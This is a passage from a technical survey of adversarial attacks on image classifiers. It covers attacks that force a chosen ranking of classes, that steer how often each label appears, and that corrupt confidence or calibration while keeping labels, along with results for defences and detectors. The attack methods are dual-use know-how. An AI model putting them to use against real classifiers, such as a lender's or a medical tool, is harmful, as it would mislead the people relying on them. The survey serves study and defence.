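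Without the adjustment for meaning, $P$ gives five target classes on ImageNet probabilities of about 0.33, 0.24, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10. The other 995 classes share the remaining 1.5%.

Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) point out in *QuadAttacK* that both losses can undo progress. Suppose there are five classes, the attacker wants the order 2, 3, 1, and the network currently ranks them 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are already in the right relative order, but the extended C&W loss pushes all three up against class 4 without preserving that order, and the next step may produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The loss penalises the new mistake one step later, so the flaw wastes steps but doesn't make the goal unreachable. Adversarial distillation is also unnecessarily strict, because it penalises an image that has the right order but the wrong gaps between classes.

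### QuadAttack

QuadAttack keeps the inequalities and drops the surrogate loss. It relies on the cone having flat walls, which makes the nearest point inside it easy to find. Each iteration has these steps:

1. Run the current image through the network to get its feature vector $h$.
2. Find the nearest feature vector $\hat h$ with the desired order, by solving
$$\min_{\hat h} \lVert \hat h - h \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\,(W\hat h + b) \ge 0.2.$$
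3. Take one gradient step on the pixels that reduces the distance between $h$ and $\hat h$, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range and repeat.

Each row of the matrix $D$ contains one 1 and one −1 and encodes one inequality, such as "class 2 above class 3". The 0.2 keeps $\hat h$ slightly inside the cone instead of on its boundary. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, for which fast exact solvers exist.

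The nearest point in a cone is often close to a tie. If the features of the cat picture were its logits (2, 1, 0), the nearest point with the order dog, fox, cat would be (0.8, 1.0, 1.2), which is close to (1, 1, 1), where all three classes tie.

The third step is the weakest because the quadratic program does not account for the earlier layers. As a result, $\hat h$ may not be the feature vector of any real image, and a small change in feature space may require a large change in pixels.

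### Success rates and perturbation sizes

An attack with enough steps can easily control a classifier's top five classes and their order. Zhang and Wu attacked normally trained versions of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried nine weightings of the perturbation penalty, with 1,000 steps each, and both of their methods produced the chosen top five for every image. On ResNet-50, the average L2 size of the perturbation was 1.35 for adversarial distillation and 2.16 for the extended C&W attack. An L2 size of 1.35 spread over 150,528 values typically changes each value by less than one brightness level, though the largest single change averaged about 11 levels. Forcing one chosen label took an L2 size of 0.47, so controlling five ordered places took a perturbation about three times as large.

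With only 30 steps per weighting, success on ResNet-50 fell to 81% for adversarial distillation and 29% for the C&W version. Paniagua and colleagues concentrated on such small budgets. Their 2023 tests used five random target lists for each of 1,000 images, with these average success rates after a single run of 60 steps:

| Attack | $k$ | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
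| Adversarial distillation | 10 | 10.0% | 51.1% | 0% | 5.3% |
| QuadAttack | 10 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 84.8% | 97.8% |
| QuadAttack | 15 | 94.0% | 98.5% | 70.6% | 93.1% |
| QuadAttack | 20 | 25.5% | 91.8% | 59.6% | 75.0% |

Adversarial distillation failed completely at 15 and 20. The table compares the methods at equal numbers of steps, but on ResNet-50 adversarial distillation ran about 13 times as many steps per second as QuadAttack. The comparison therefore favors QuadAttack by giving it more computing time.

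The perturbations grew with $k$. On ResNet-50, the average L2 size rose from 5.06 for ten places to 7.74 for twenty, and the largest change to any value rose from 14 to 24 brightness steps. These sizes depend on the search as much as on the network. Trying nine weightings of 60 steps each cut the L2 size for ten places from 5.06 to 1.94.

A successor, RisingAttack, works directly on the pixels. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations of the Right Singular Vectors*, approximate the whole network as linear around the current image and look for the smallest pixel change that gives the right order under that approximation. They reduce the problem to the few directions in image space that affect the relevant logits. (Their derivation multiplies a set of inequalities by a rotation matrix, which doesn't generally preserve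 them. The success rates are unaffected, because they depend on the network's actual output.) After 60 steps the results were:

| $k$ | Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | QuadAttack | 83.4% | 83.4% | 78.3% | 96.1% |
| 20 | RisingAttack | 83.1% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 25 | QuadAttack | 60.2% | 17.3% | 68.7% | 86.4% |
| 25 | RisingAttack | 84.2% | 93.7% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
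| 30 | QuadAttack | 20.8% | 0% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| 30 | RisingAttack | 66.4% | 40.7% | 95.3% | 51.5% |

When RisingAttack targeted the top twenty places in the ranking, its largest change to any pixel value averaged 7 brightness steps on ResNet-50 and DeiT-B, 9 on ViT-B and 12 on DenseNet-121. For the top thirty places, this average ranged from 13 to 27 steps, well above the 8 steps that researchers commonly treat as the largest change people will overlook.

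### Where success breaks down

On these figures, control over the ranking weakens somewhere between 20 and 30 places when the attack runs for 60 steps. With 30 steps it weakens at fewer places, and RisingAttack's success rate at 30 places fell to 0.2% on ResNet-50 and zero on DenseNet-121.

The breakdown is probably due more to the search than to the networks. An image with the right first ten classes also has the right first five, so the share of lists that can be reached can't rise as the list length $k$ grows. On ViT-B, RisingAttack produced the chosen first ten classes in 99.4% of cases but the first five of those same lists in only 57.1%. It must therefore have missed an existing solution in most of its failures at five. QuadAttack reached 99.8% on the same task.

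The results also depend on the model's particular weights. QuadAttack's success rate at twenty places on ResNet-50 was 25.5% in the 2023 tests and 83.4% in the 2025 tests, which used a differently trained copy of the same architecture and somewhat different settings. All the models had ordinary training, so none of these figures apply to defended networks.

The size of the perturbation an attack needs depends on which classes it promotes. With their large budget on ResNet-50, Zhang and Wu needed an average L2 size of 0.65 to promote the five wrong classes that already scored highest, and 1.47 for the five that scored lowest. Paniagua and colleagues (2025) report that the lowest-scoring classes were no harder to promote than random ones, which they call counterintuitive. Zhang and Wu similarly needed 1.35 for random targets, almost as much as for the lowest-scoring ones, because a random choice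 among 999 classes mostly picks classes that the network already ranked far down.

The experiments also don't test the most worrying use of these attacks. In 2023, Paniagua and colleagues imagined an attack on a tool that sorts mammograms by cancer risk, in which the attacker replaces "very high" with "moderate, low, minimal", a sequence plausible enough to avoid suspicion. But they tested random lists such as "sea cucumber, barrow, odometer", which would look suspicious to anyone who saw them. Plausible lists are probably easier to produce. In Zhang and Wu's tests, targeting five classes similar in meaning to the correct one took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.05, compared with 1.39 for the five least similar.

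### Reordering below an unchanged first place

No experiment on an ordinary single-label classifier appears to have kept the top class fixed while reordering the classes below it. The mathematics would hardly change, since the attacker would put the correct class first in the target list and run the same quadratic program. Such an attack could corrupt a top-five list or a prediction set without changing the predicted label. It might also need a smaller perturbation, because no target class would have to overtake the top one.

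The nearest evidence comes from multi-label classifiers, which can give one image several labels. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that scores 20 kinds of object separately and reports every object that scores at least 0.5. One of their attacks, Rank I, targets only the order of the scores. In one test on 100 images that each contained a person and at least one other object, they tried to rank "person" below the other objects. The resulting order was almost entirely as intended, and "person" still scored above 0.5 in 98% of the images. The average perturbation was 0.14 brightness steps, compared with 1.57 for an attack that removed the label.

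That comparison overstates how easy reordering is, because "person" may already have ranked last among the objects present in some images, leaving nothing for Rank I to change. A second test raised "sheep" above all the other absent objects in images without sheep. The "sheep" label stayed off in 83% of them, but Rank I used a larger perturbation than the label-flipping attack (3.04 steps compared with 1.93). Such a network also doesn't normalize its scores with a softmax, so neither result carries over directly to a classifier that picks one label.

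### Controlling how often each label appears

An attacker can also control the output across many inputs. Ordinary attacks tend to send inputs to a few favoured labels, and a defender who monitors label frequencies might notice. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, choose the target label at random for each input, with probabilities that produce any overall mix the attacker wants. If $p$ holds the original label frequencies and $\tilde p$ the desired ones, they look for a matrix $T$ with

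$$p\,T = \tilde p,$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving an input from class $i$ to class $j$. A linear program finds a suitable $T$ while keeping the diagonal small, because a diagonal entry is the chance that an input keeps its label. Some classes are out of reach for a given input within the perturbation budget, so the attack picks only among those it can reach.

The main test used one-second recordings of spoken commands in 12 classes rather than images. At a moderate budget, a targeted version of DeepFool could fool the network on at most 87.5% of recordings. The variant that most closely matched the desired label frequencies fooled it on 79.7%, and another fooled it on 87.2% with a slightly looser match. For these variants, the largest error in any label's frequency, averaged over 100 randomly chosen mixes of labels, was below 9 percentage points. At the smallest budget, the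 attack could fool the network on only about 4% of recordings, which left little room to control the label frequencies.

### How the regions meet

On a flat map, three countries often meet at a point, but four rarely do. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, all 1,000 decision regions can meet at one point without any coincidence. Attacks that force a chosen ranking of classes provide evidence on how close an ordinary photograph is to points where many regions meet.

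Paniagua and colleagues noted in 2023 that when the targets were very different from the original predictions, the attacked image often had only small gaps between the target classes. This is partly a result of the method, because the nearest point of a cone tends to lie near a tie. The distance in pixels, however, is a finding about the network. On DenseNet-121, RisingAttack reached all five of its random lists of fifteen classes from each of the 1,000 photographs, and the largest change to any pixel averaged about 9 brightness steps. DeepFool's swaps show that the runner-up's region is usually the closest. These results show that a little further out there are images for which the network ranks fifteen unrelated classes at the top in an arbitrary order.

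All the photographs shared the same five lists, which are a small sample of the possible lists. Even if only 55% of all possible lists were reachable, five randomly chosen lists would all be reachable about one time in twenty. Each success also identifies only one image, and the set of images with that exact order may be so thin that slight noise would change the order.

On clean photographs, similar classes tend to rank near each other. When the picture shows a redshank, a wading bird, the network's next few guesses are other shorebirds. Yet an attack can also produce a random list such as "sea cucumber, barrow, odometer". In Zhang and Wu's top-five tests, random lists needed pixel changes only about a third larger than lists of similar classes did. If the network's scores for similar classes had to rise and fall together, such lists would be impossible to produce. The sensible order on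 ordinary photographs therefore seems to depend mostly on the photographs, and small changes to the pixels can move the scores of related classes almost independently.

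## Experiments that change the confidence and keep the label

Almost all the attacks on rankings also changed the label. Galil and El-Yaniv built Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which changes the confidence but keeps every label. It targets the order of the confidences across many images, because that order determines which predictions a selective classifier accepts.

### How ACE works

For an image $x$ with predicted label $\hat y$, ACE goes as follows:

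1. Compute the gradient of the confidence $\kappa$ in $\hat y$ with respect to the pixels, and keep only its sign: $\eta = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x, \hat y))$.
2. If $\hat y$ is the right answer, lower the confidence with the step $\tilde x = x - \varepsilon\eta$. This moves the image towards the decision boundary.
3. If $\hat y$ is wrong, raise the confidence with the step $\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\eta$. This moves the image away from the boundary.
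4. Run the classifier on $\tilde x$. If the label is still $\hat y$, stop and use $\tilde x$.
5. If the label has changed, halve $\varepsilon$ and try again from the original image. After 15 attempts, return the image unaltered.

Each new attempt is a shorter step in the same direction $\eta$. The method is FGSM with the confidence in place of the loss, plus a check that the label stays the same. The gradient comes from the network under attack in the white-box version, and from a substitute made of ten ResNet-50 networks in the black-box version, where the attacker queries the target only for its label.

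In one example, EfficientNet labels two pictures "tank", but only one shows a tank and the other shows a pair of binoculars. Before the attack, the network has much higher confidence in the correct label, but afterwards it has higher confidence in the wrong one.

### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the black-box budgets were 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05, or 0.13, 1.3 and 13 brightness steps. The white-box budgets were one-tenth as large.

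Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The curve gives the selective risk at each level of coverage, and the area under it is the average of those risks, usually multiplied by 1,000. Two reference values help in reading it. If a classifier with error rate $e$ had confidences in random order, its selective risk would be $e$ at every coverage. In the worst possible order, every wrong prediction comes before every right one. The risk is then 1 up to coverage $e$ and $e/c$ at any higher coverage $c$, which gives an area of

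$$\int_0^e 1\,dc + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\,(1 - \ln e).$$

The table compares these two values with the white-box results, all multiplied by 1,000.

| Network | Clean | Random order | ACE, 0.13 steps | ACE, 1.3 steps | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70 | 240 | 269 | 555 | 582 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 69 | 223 | 292 | 553 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 90 | 282 | 377 | 625 | 638 |
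| DenseNet-161 | 67 | 229 | 261 | 522 | 566 |
| VGG-16 | 81 | 265 | 362 | 572 | 617 |

With a change of 0.13 brightness steps, ranking predictions by confidence was worse than ordering them randomly for all five networks. With 1.3 steps, the rankings came within 8% of the worst possible order. Almost all of EfficientNet's most confident 20% of predictions were then wrong, while its accuracy over all images stayed at 77.67%.

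An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps, so saving the picture would erase a change of 0.13 steps. An attacker using the smaller budget would therefore have to alter the pixel values after the software has loaded the file.

The black-box attack was weaker. At 1.3 steps the AURC was between 185 and 237 on four of the networks, somewhat lower than a random order would give. On ResNet-50 it was 437, presumably because the substitute consisted of ResNet-50s. At 13 steps all five networks were worse than random. But on VGG-16 at coverages above 0.6, the 1.3-step attack produced a higher selective risk than the 13-step one. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that one long step in a fixed direction overshoots, and suggest taking several small steps as PGD does. That would probably do more damage than these figures show.

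### Ensembles, dropout and a trained selector

Averaging several networks gave some protection against the smaller budget. In Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box tests at 0.13 steps, a single network had an AURC of 269, while ensembles of three, five and ten ResNet-50s had AURCs of 177, 155 and 134. At 1.3 steps the advantage nearly vanished, and even the ensemble of ten had an AURC of 511. In the black-box setting, an ensemble of five had an AURC of 279 when the substitute was also made of ResNet-50s and 182 when it was made of other architectures.

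MC-Dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and computes an uncertainty score, here the entropy, from the averaged output. The attack succeeded against this method too, and running the network 30 times instead of 10 made little difference in the black-box tests. An attacker can also target the entropy indirectly, by aiming at the ordinary softmax confidence. On MobileNetV2 with 30 runs and a budget of 1.3 steps, this indirect attack gave an AURC of 623, compared with 588 for aiming at the entropy itself. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that the indirect attack is generally stronger at larger budgets, but on VGG-16 with ten runs it was clearly weaker (408 against 521).

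SelectiveNet has a separate output, the selector, trained to choose which images to answer. Galil and El-Yaniv tested two versions on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The ResNet-18 version answered 64.8% of the images with an error rate of 0.12%. An attack of 1.3 steps on the softmax confidence raised that rate to 7.96%, above the network's 5.17% error rate over all images. The rate would be 7.98% (5.17/0.648) if all the network's mistakes were among the answered images, so the attack moved nearly all of them into that group. The VGG-16 version's error rate rose from 0.67% to 8.29%, just below its maximum of 8.30%. Attacking the selector directly raised the error rates slightly less, to 7.47% and 7.72%.

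### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues aim at calibration instead of the order. Their four attacks all keep the predicted label fixed:

- Underconfidence: minimise the predicted class's lead in probability over the runner-up.
- Overconfidence: minimise the gap between the confidence and 1.
- Maximum miscalibration: run the underconfidence attack on images the network gets right and the overconfidence attack on those it gets wrong.
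- Random confidence: draw a target between $1/K$ and 1 for each image, and run whichever of the first two attacks moves the confidence towards it.

The main version is black-box and builds on Square Attack, a random search that alters square patches of the image. The search keeps a new patch only if it lowers the loss and leaves the label unchanged. It stops when the loss is below 0.01 or after 1,000 trials. Each pixel value can change by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, well above the usual limit of 8.

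The targets were ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs in 101 categories) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). Each attack ran on 500 test images, with three training runs per network. The last five columns give the ECE.

| Network, dataset | Accuracy | Mean clean confidence | Clean | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
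|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.936 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.882 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
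| ViT, GTSRB | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

In four of the six rows, the overconfidence attack improved calibration, which it was meant to worsen. In those four rows and no others, the network was underconfident, meaning its accuracy was higher than its mean confidence. Raising its confidence therefore brought the two figures closer together.

The attack can do harm even when it lowers the ECE. On Caltech-101, ResNet-50's mean confidence rose to 0.992 while 3.4% of its answers were still wrong, so the confidence scores would have given a user little warning of the errors. These errors have little effect on the ECE because there are so few of them.

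Larger networks weren't consistently safer. On CIFAR-100, the maximum miscalibration attack produced an ECE of 0.531 on ResNet-18, 0.606 on ResNet-50 and 0.539 on ResNet-152, though attacking the larger networks took more queries. A white-box version based on PGD was often weaker than the black-box one, with an ECE of only 0.187 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. To stop PGD from flipping labels, Obadinma and colleagues discarded a random share of each update, which they blame for the weaker results.

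### The ceiling on ECE and the two-way tie

The highest ECE an attacker can reach without changing labels follows from simple arithmetic. Let $q$ be the accuracy and $K$ the number of classes. On the share $1-q$ of images that the network gets wrong, accuracy is 0 and the confidence can rise to 1, for a gap of 1. On the share $q$ that it gets right, accuracy is 1 and the confidence can't fall below $1/K$, for a gap of $1-1/K$. The weighted sum is

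$$q\left(1 - \frac1K\right) + (1-q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}.$$

An attack can approach this ceiling but not reach it, because at a confidence of exactly $1/K$ all the classes tie and there is no predicted label to preserve. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the ceiling is $1 - 0.881/100$, or 0.99, and the measured value was 0.606.

Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of iterations, but their data fit that explanation poorly. The median attack on this network took about 42 of the 1,000 queries allowed, and the ECE levelled off around 500 iterations, with only minor gains up to 5,000.

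Their underconfidence loss explains more, because it is lowest when the top two classes tie. In a three-class network, the logits (1.00, 0.99, −5) give a confidence of 0.50 and a loss of 0.005, so the search stops there. The logits (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) give a much lower confidence of 0.37 but a higher loss of 0.035. The search would therefore select the first image, although the second is more underconfident.

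If every right answer ended in a tie at 0.5 and every wrong one had a confidence of 1, the ECE would be $1 - q/2$, or 0.56. The mean confidence after the attack was 0.502. If the wrong answers had confidences close to 1, the right ones must have averaged about 0.43, which gives an ECE of 0.62. This is close to the measured 0.606 and suggests that most CIFAR-100 images stopped near a tie between two classes. On Caltech-101 and GTSRB, ResNet-50's ECE was well below the value for a two-way tie (0.397 and 0.419, against about 0.52 and 0.51). Many of those images can't have reached a tie, so the iteration limit or the perturbation budget probably mattered there.

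In *The Confidence Trap*, a study of graph neural networks, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify this flaw. These models classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, and the attacker adds or removes links. The researchers replace the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, which keeps falling until all classes are equally probable. On the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, this change alone raised the ECE under attack for all nine calibration methods they tested, in one case from 0.054 to 0.104. The same loss could behave differently on images, where an attacker can make much finer changes than adding a link.

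### The inverse adversarial attack

A test on images comes from Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*. They look for images that the network labels correctly with as little confidence as possible, by minimising

$$L = -\log p_y \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j.$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label $y$, and the second rewards an even spread over all $K$ classes. Setting the derivative with respect to each logit to zero gives the minimum:

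$$p_y = \frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}, \qquad p_j = \frac{\lambda/K}{1+\lambda} \quad (j \ne y).$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 5$, the correct class ends at 0.25 and each of the others at 0.083. The correct class always leads by $1/(1+\lambda)$, so a larger $\lambda$ lowers the confidence but also shrinks the lead. Because the search never reaches the exact minimum, a smaller lead means more labels change by accident. Cheng and colleagues chose $\lambda = 5$.

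The result is a signed score, in effect mean confidence minus accuracy, so negative values mean underconfidence. With a budget of 0.03 (about 8 brightness steps) and full access to the network, the score was −0.69 on ResNet-18, −0.72 on MobileNet and −0.24 on VGG-19. The attack's loss is designed to push the score down to −0.75 at the lowest, and the first two networks came close to that. Mean confidence on ResNet-18 was at most 0.31, since accuracy can't exceed 1, whereas a two-way tie would have left it near 0.5.

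On one ImageNet photograph of a Samoyed, the attack cut ResNet-50's confidence from 40.1% to 2.3% and kept the label. An ordinary attack with the same budget turned the dog into another breed with 76% confidence. (With 1,000 classes and $\lambda = 5$ the minimum is at 17%, so this picture must come from a larger $\lambda$ or from a search that overshot.)

Unlike the other attacks, the inverse attack can change the predicted label, because it pulls every image towards the correct label, including images the network had misclassified. VGG-19 labelled a photograph of a mosque "water tower" with 67.2% confidence, and the attack changed the label to the correct one, with 4.7% confidence. Cheng and colleagues compare their attack with the underconfidence attack in tables that contain no numbers, so the size of any advantage on the same network is unknown.

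### Lowering confidence is cheaper than raising it

Obadinma and colleagues took images with a clean confidence of about 80% or 90% and counted the queries needed to move it by ten percentage points either way. The averages were:

| Network, dataset | 80% down | 80% up | 90% down | 90% up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 17.5 | 30.0 | 39.4 | 225.6 |
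| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 9.2 | 18.6 | 11.7 | 98.5 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 8.8 | 55.8 | 20.0 | 883.7 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 149.5 | 323.9 | 264.7 | 700.7 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 16.1 | 140.1 | 31.0 | 235.3 |

Lowering the confidence took fewer queries than raising it in every case, partly because of the softmax. The same ten-point change in confidence can require different changes in the logits. A better unit is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which measures how far the predicted class's logit lies above all the others combined. Going from 80% down to 70% changes the log-odds by 0.54, while going up to 90% changes it by 0.81, or 1.5 times as much. On ResNet-50, raising the confidence took between 1.5 and 2 times as many queries as lowering it, so the softmax accounts for much of the asymmetry there. On ViT it took between 2 and 9 times as many, which leaves a difference that the softmax does not explain.

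The comparison at 90% is less informative because a rise of ten points would require a confidence of exactly 100%, which the softmax never reaches. Even a rise to 99% is about three times as large in log-odds as a fall to 80%.

### Transfer and detection

Confidence attacks developed on one network transfer unevenly to others. ACE transferred well from substitute networks in black-box tests because it checks each image against the target and only needs to disturb the ranking of images by confidence. Obadinma and colleagues tested underconfidence attacks made for ViT on ResNet-50, which had a mean confidence of 0.916 and an ECE of 0.051 on CIFAR-100 before the attacks. The black-box version changed these to 0.780 and 0.104, and the PGD version to 0.729 and 0.196. Cheng and colleagues' attack barely transferred, since the signed score was slightly positive in all six pairings of different networks,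 between 0.015 and 0.070, which means the targets weren't underconfident.

Obadinma and colleagues also tried the images made for ViT on an ensemble of ViT and ResNet-50, and they conclude that the ensemble is still vulnerable to calibration attacks. Their figures, however, point to ordinary label flipping. The gap between accuracy and mean confidence can't exceed the ECE. With the PGD images, the ensemble had a mean confidence of 0.637 and an ECE of 0.048, so its accuracy was at most 0.685, compared with at least 0.892 on clean images. The attack must therefore have changed the label on at least a fifth of the images. It is supposed to keep the label unchanged, but it has no way to ensure this on a network that the attacker never queries.

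Detectors that look for signs of tampering in an image or in the network's internal activations were less reliable against calibration attacks than against ordinary ones. In Obadinma and colleagues' tests of three detectors, detection accuracy often dropped by more than 20 percentage points, and sometimes to little better than guessing. The detectors performed better against white-box overconfidence attacks and white-box attacks on traffic signs. Monitoring the classifier's mean confidence is simpler and might catch the strongest attacks, since a fall from 0.92 to 0.50 would be obvious even if the classifier's accuracy stayed the same.

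### Defences

Obadinma and colleagues tested nine defences on both networks against the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. These are the ECEs for ResNet-50:

| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | Caltech-101, attacked | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | Divides all logits by one number | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
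| Multi-domain temperature scaling | Picks a temperature for each image from its features | 0.068 | 0.617 | 0.319 | 0.468 |
| Splines | Corrects confidences with a fitted curve | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| DCA | Penalises gaps between confidence and accuracy in training | 0.049 | 0.604 | 0.418 | 0.389 |
| SAM | Trains towards weights whose neighbours also have low loss | 0.033 | 0.609 | 0.429 | 0.384 |
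| AAA | Alters the output scores to mislead attackers who query them | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD images | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Calibration attack training | Trains on under- and overconfident images | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| Compression scaling | Moves low confidences into a narrow high range | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Methods that improve calibration on clean images mostly had no effect under attack. Splines did badly on CIFAR-100 and well on the other two datasets. Training on calibration attacks, a defence designed for this threat, protected less than ordinary adversarial training, although it reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-100 (to 84.2%, against 79.0%). It may have protected less because its training images came from the white-box version of the attack, which is weak.

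Compression scaling had the lowest attacked ECE in five of the six combinations of network and dataset, but this overstates how well it repairs the confidences. On a classifier that is right 97% of the time, high confidence on every image gives a low ECE, even if the confidences don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The method is also meant to keep most images in the same order of confidence. A maximum miscalibration attack gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, so a selective classifier would still accept the wrong ones first.

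AAA's good results also depend on attackers relying on the reported scores, which it alters to mislead them. A white-box attacker could compute the original logits instead.

Obadinma and colleagues also attacked three heavily defended CIFAR-100 networks from a public robustness leaderboard. The networks' ECEs rose only to 0.21 to 0.25, but they were already 0.14 to 0.19 before the attack, and the networks' accuracies were just 62% to 69%.

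Adversarial training also gave mixed results against ACE. Galil and El-Yaniv compared an ordinary EfficientNet with one trained partly on adversarial images and report no significant gain in robustness. Their white-box figures do show a benefit at 0.13 brightness steps, where the AURC was 145 with adversarial training and 292 without. At 1.3 steps it was 570 with adversarial training and 553 without. They suggest that adversarial training focuses on large perturbations that cross the decision boundary, and that training on smaller ones might help more.

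More recent work confirms that resistance to label flips and reliable confidence are separate properties. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that several adversarial training methods raised accuracy under attack but made uncertainty a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Their experiments used ordinary label-flipping attacks, so the networks might do even worse against an attack on the confidence itself. *CalCErt* (2026), which develops certified bounds on calibration, also warns that robust accuracy does not imply robust calibration.

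Cheng and colleagues found that training on underconfident images gave the best resistance to their inverse attack, and that combining it with adversarial training also kept the usual robustness to PGD. Networks trained to report low confidence on any perturbed image were especially vulnerable, since both the training and the attack lower confidence.

### What the attacker has to know

ACE and the maximum miscalibration attack both need the correct label of every image to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this as a weakness for large-scale attacks. An attacker who photographs the objects knows their labels, but one who tampers with a stream of other people's pictures usually doesn't. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's predictions in place of the correct labels. But when both models make the same mistake, the attacker would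 treat it as a correct answer and lower the target model's confidence in it, which helps the defender.

An attacker hardly needs the labels to damage calibration. The underconfidence attack doesn't use them, and on ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100 it reached an ECE of 0.540, compared with 0.606 for the maximum attack. If a classifier is accurate, an attacker who assumes every prediction is right will seldom be wrong. Labels matter more for an attack on the order of the confidences, because lowering all of them by similar amounts would leave right answers mostly above wrong ones. ACE's most dramatic results therefore depend on knowing which predictions are right.

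An attacker may also care about only one kind of outcome. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of someone who wants a lender to make bad loans and so raises the model's confidence in every approval and lowers it in every refusal. This attacker doesn't need to know the correct labels, and could do considerable harm even if the risk-coverage curve looked better than under ACE.

The attacks also require different kinds of access. Black-box ACE uses only the target's predicted label and a substitute model. The black-box attacks of Obadinma and colleagues need the target's probabilities, so a service that reports only labels would block them in their present form.

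### The slope inside a decision region

ACE's results show that, for the networks tested, the score can vary considerably within a decision region, at least around photographs. If the score were nearly constant until it dropped at the region's edge, an attack that had to stay inside the region would achieve little.

On ResNet-50, with a white-box budget of 0.13 brightness steps, the steps ACE ended up using averaged 84% of the full budget. ACE shortens a step only when the label changes, and then by at least half, so the full step must have changed the label on between 16% and 31% of the images. On the rest, it left the label unchanged. Across all the images, the steps ACE used still made confidence a worse guide to which predictions were correct than a random order.

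The overconfidence attack raised ViT's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.882 to 0.974. This shows that photographs don't sit at the peaks of their class's score, where no small change could raise the confidence. Many images, including some the network misclassifies, have more confident versions close by.

Temperature scaling can make confidence change more or less steeply without moving a decision boundary, so steepness alone means little. The effect of a small step matters relative to how much confidence differs between images. For these networks, a change too small to store in an ordinary image file moved the confidence by more than the typical difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

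## Experiments on uncertainty scores, rejection and prediction sets

Many systems use an uncertainty score to decide whether to answer, decline or offer several labels. If an attacker makes every image look uncertain, the system declines too often or returns lists of labels too long to be useful, which harms its availability. If the attacker makes wrong predictions look certain, the system accepts them, which harms its integrity. An attack can do either without changing the top label, though most of the attacks in these experiments were allowed to change it.

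### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and $\ln K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The clean cat picture, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, has an entropy of 0.83. Its flattened version has 1.10, almost the maximum for three classes, and its overconfident version has 0.06.

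A classifier can be unsure because the picture is ambiguous, like a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data, and more training examples wouldn't remove it. A classifier can also be unsure because its training data included nothing like the picture. This is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, and networks that fit the training data equally well may disagree about such a picture.

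A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. To classify an image, it draws $S$ settings, computes a probability vector $p^{(s)}$ with each and averages them into $\bar p$. The variance measures how much the runs disagree:

$$V = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \lVert p^{(s)}\rVert_2^2 - \lVert \bar p\rVert_2^2$$

MC-Dropout and deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, are common approximations.

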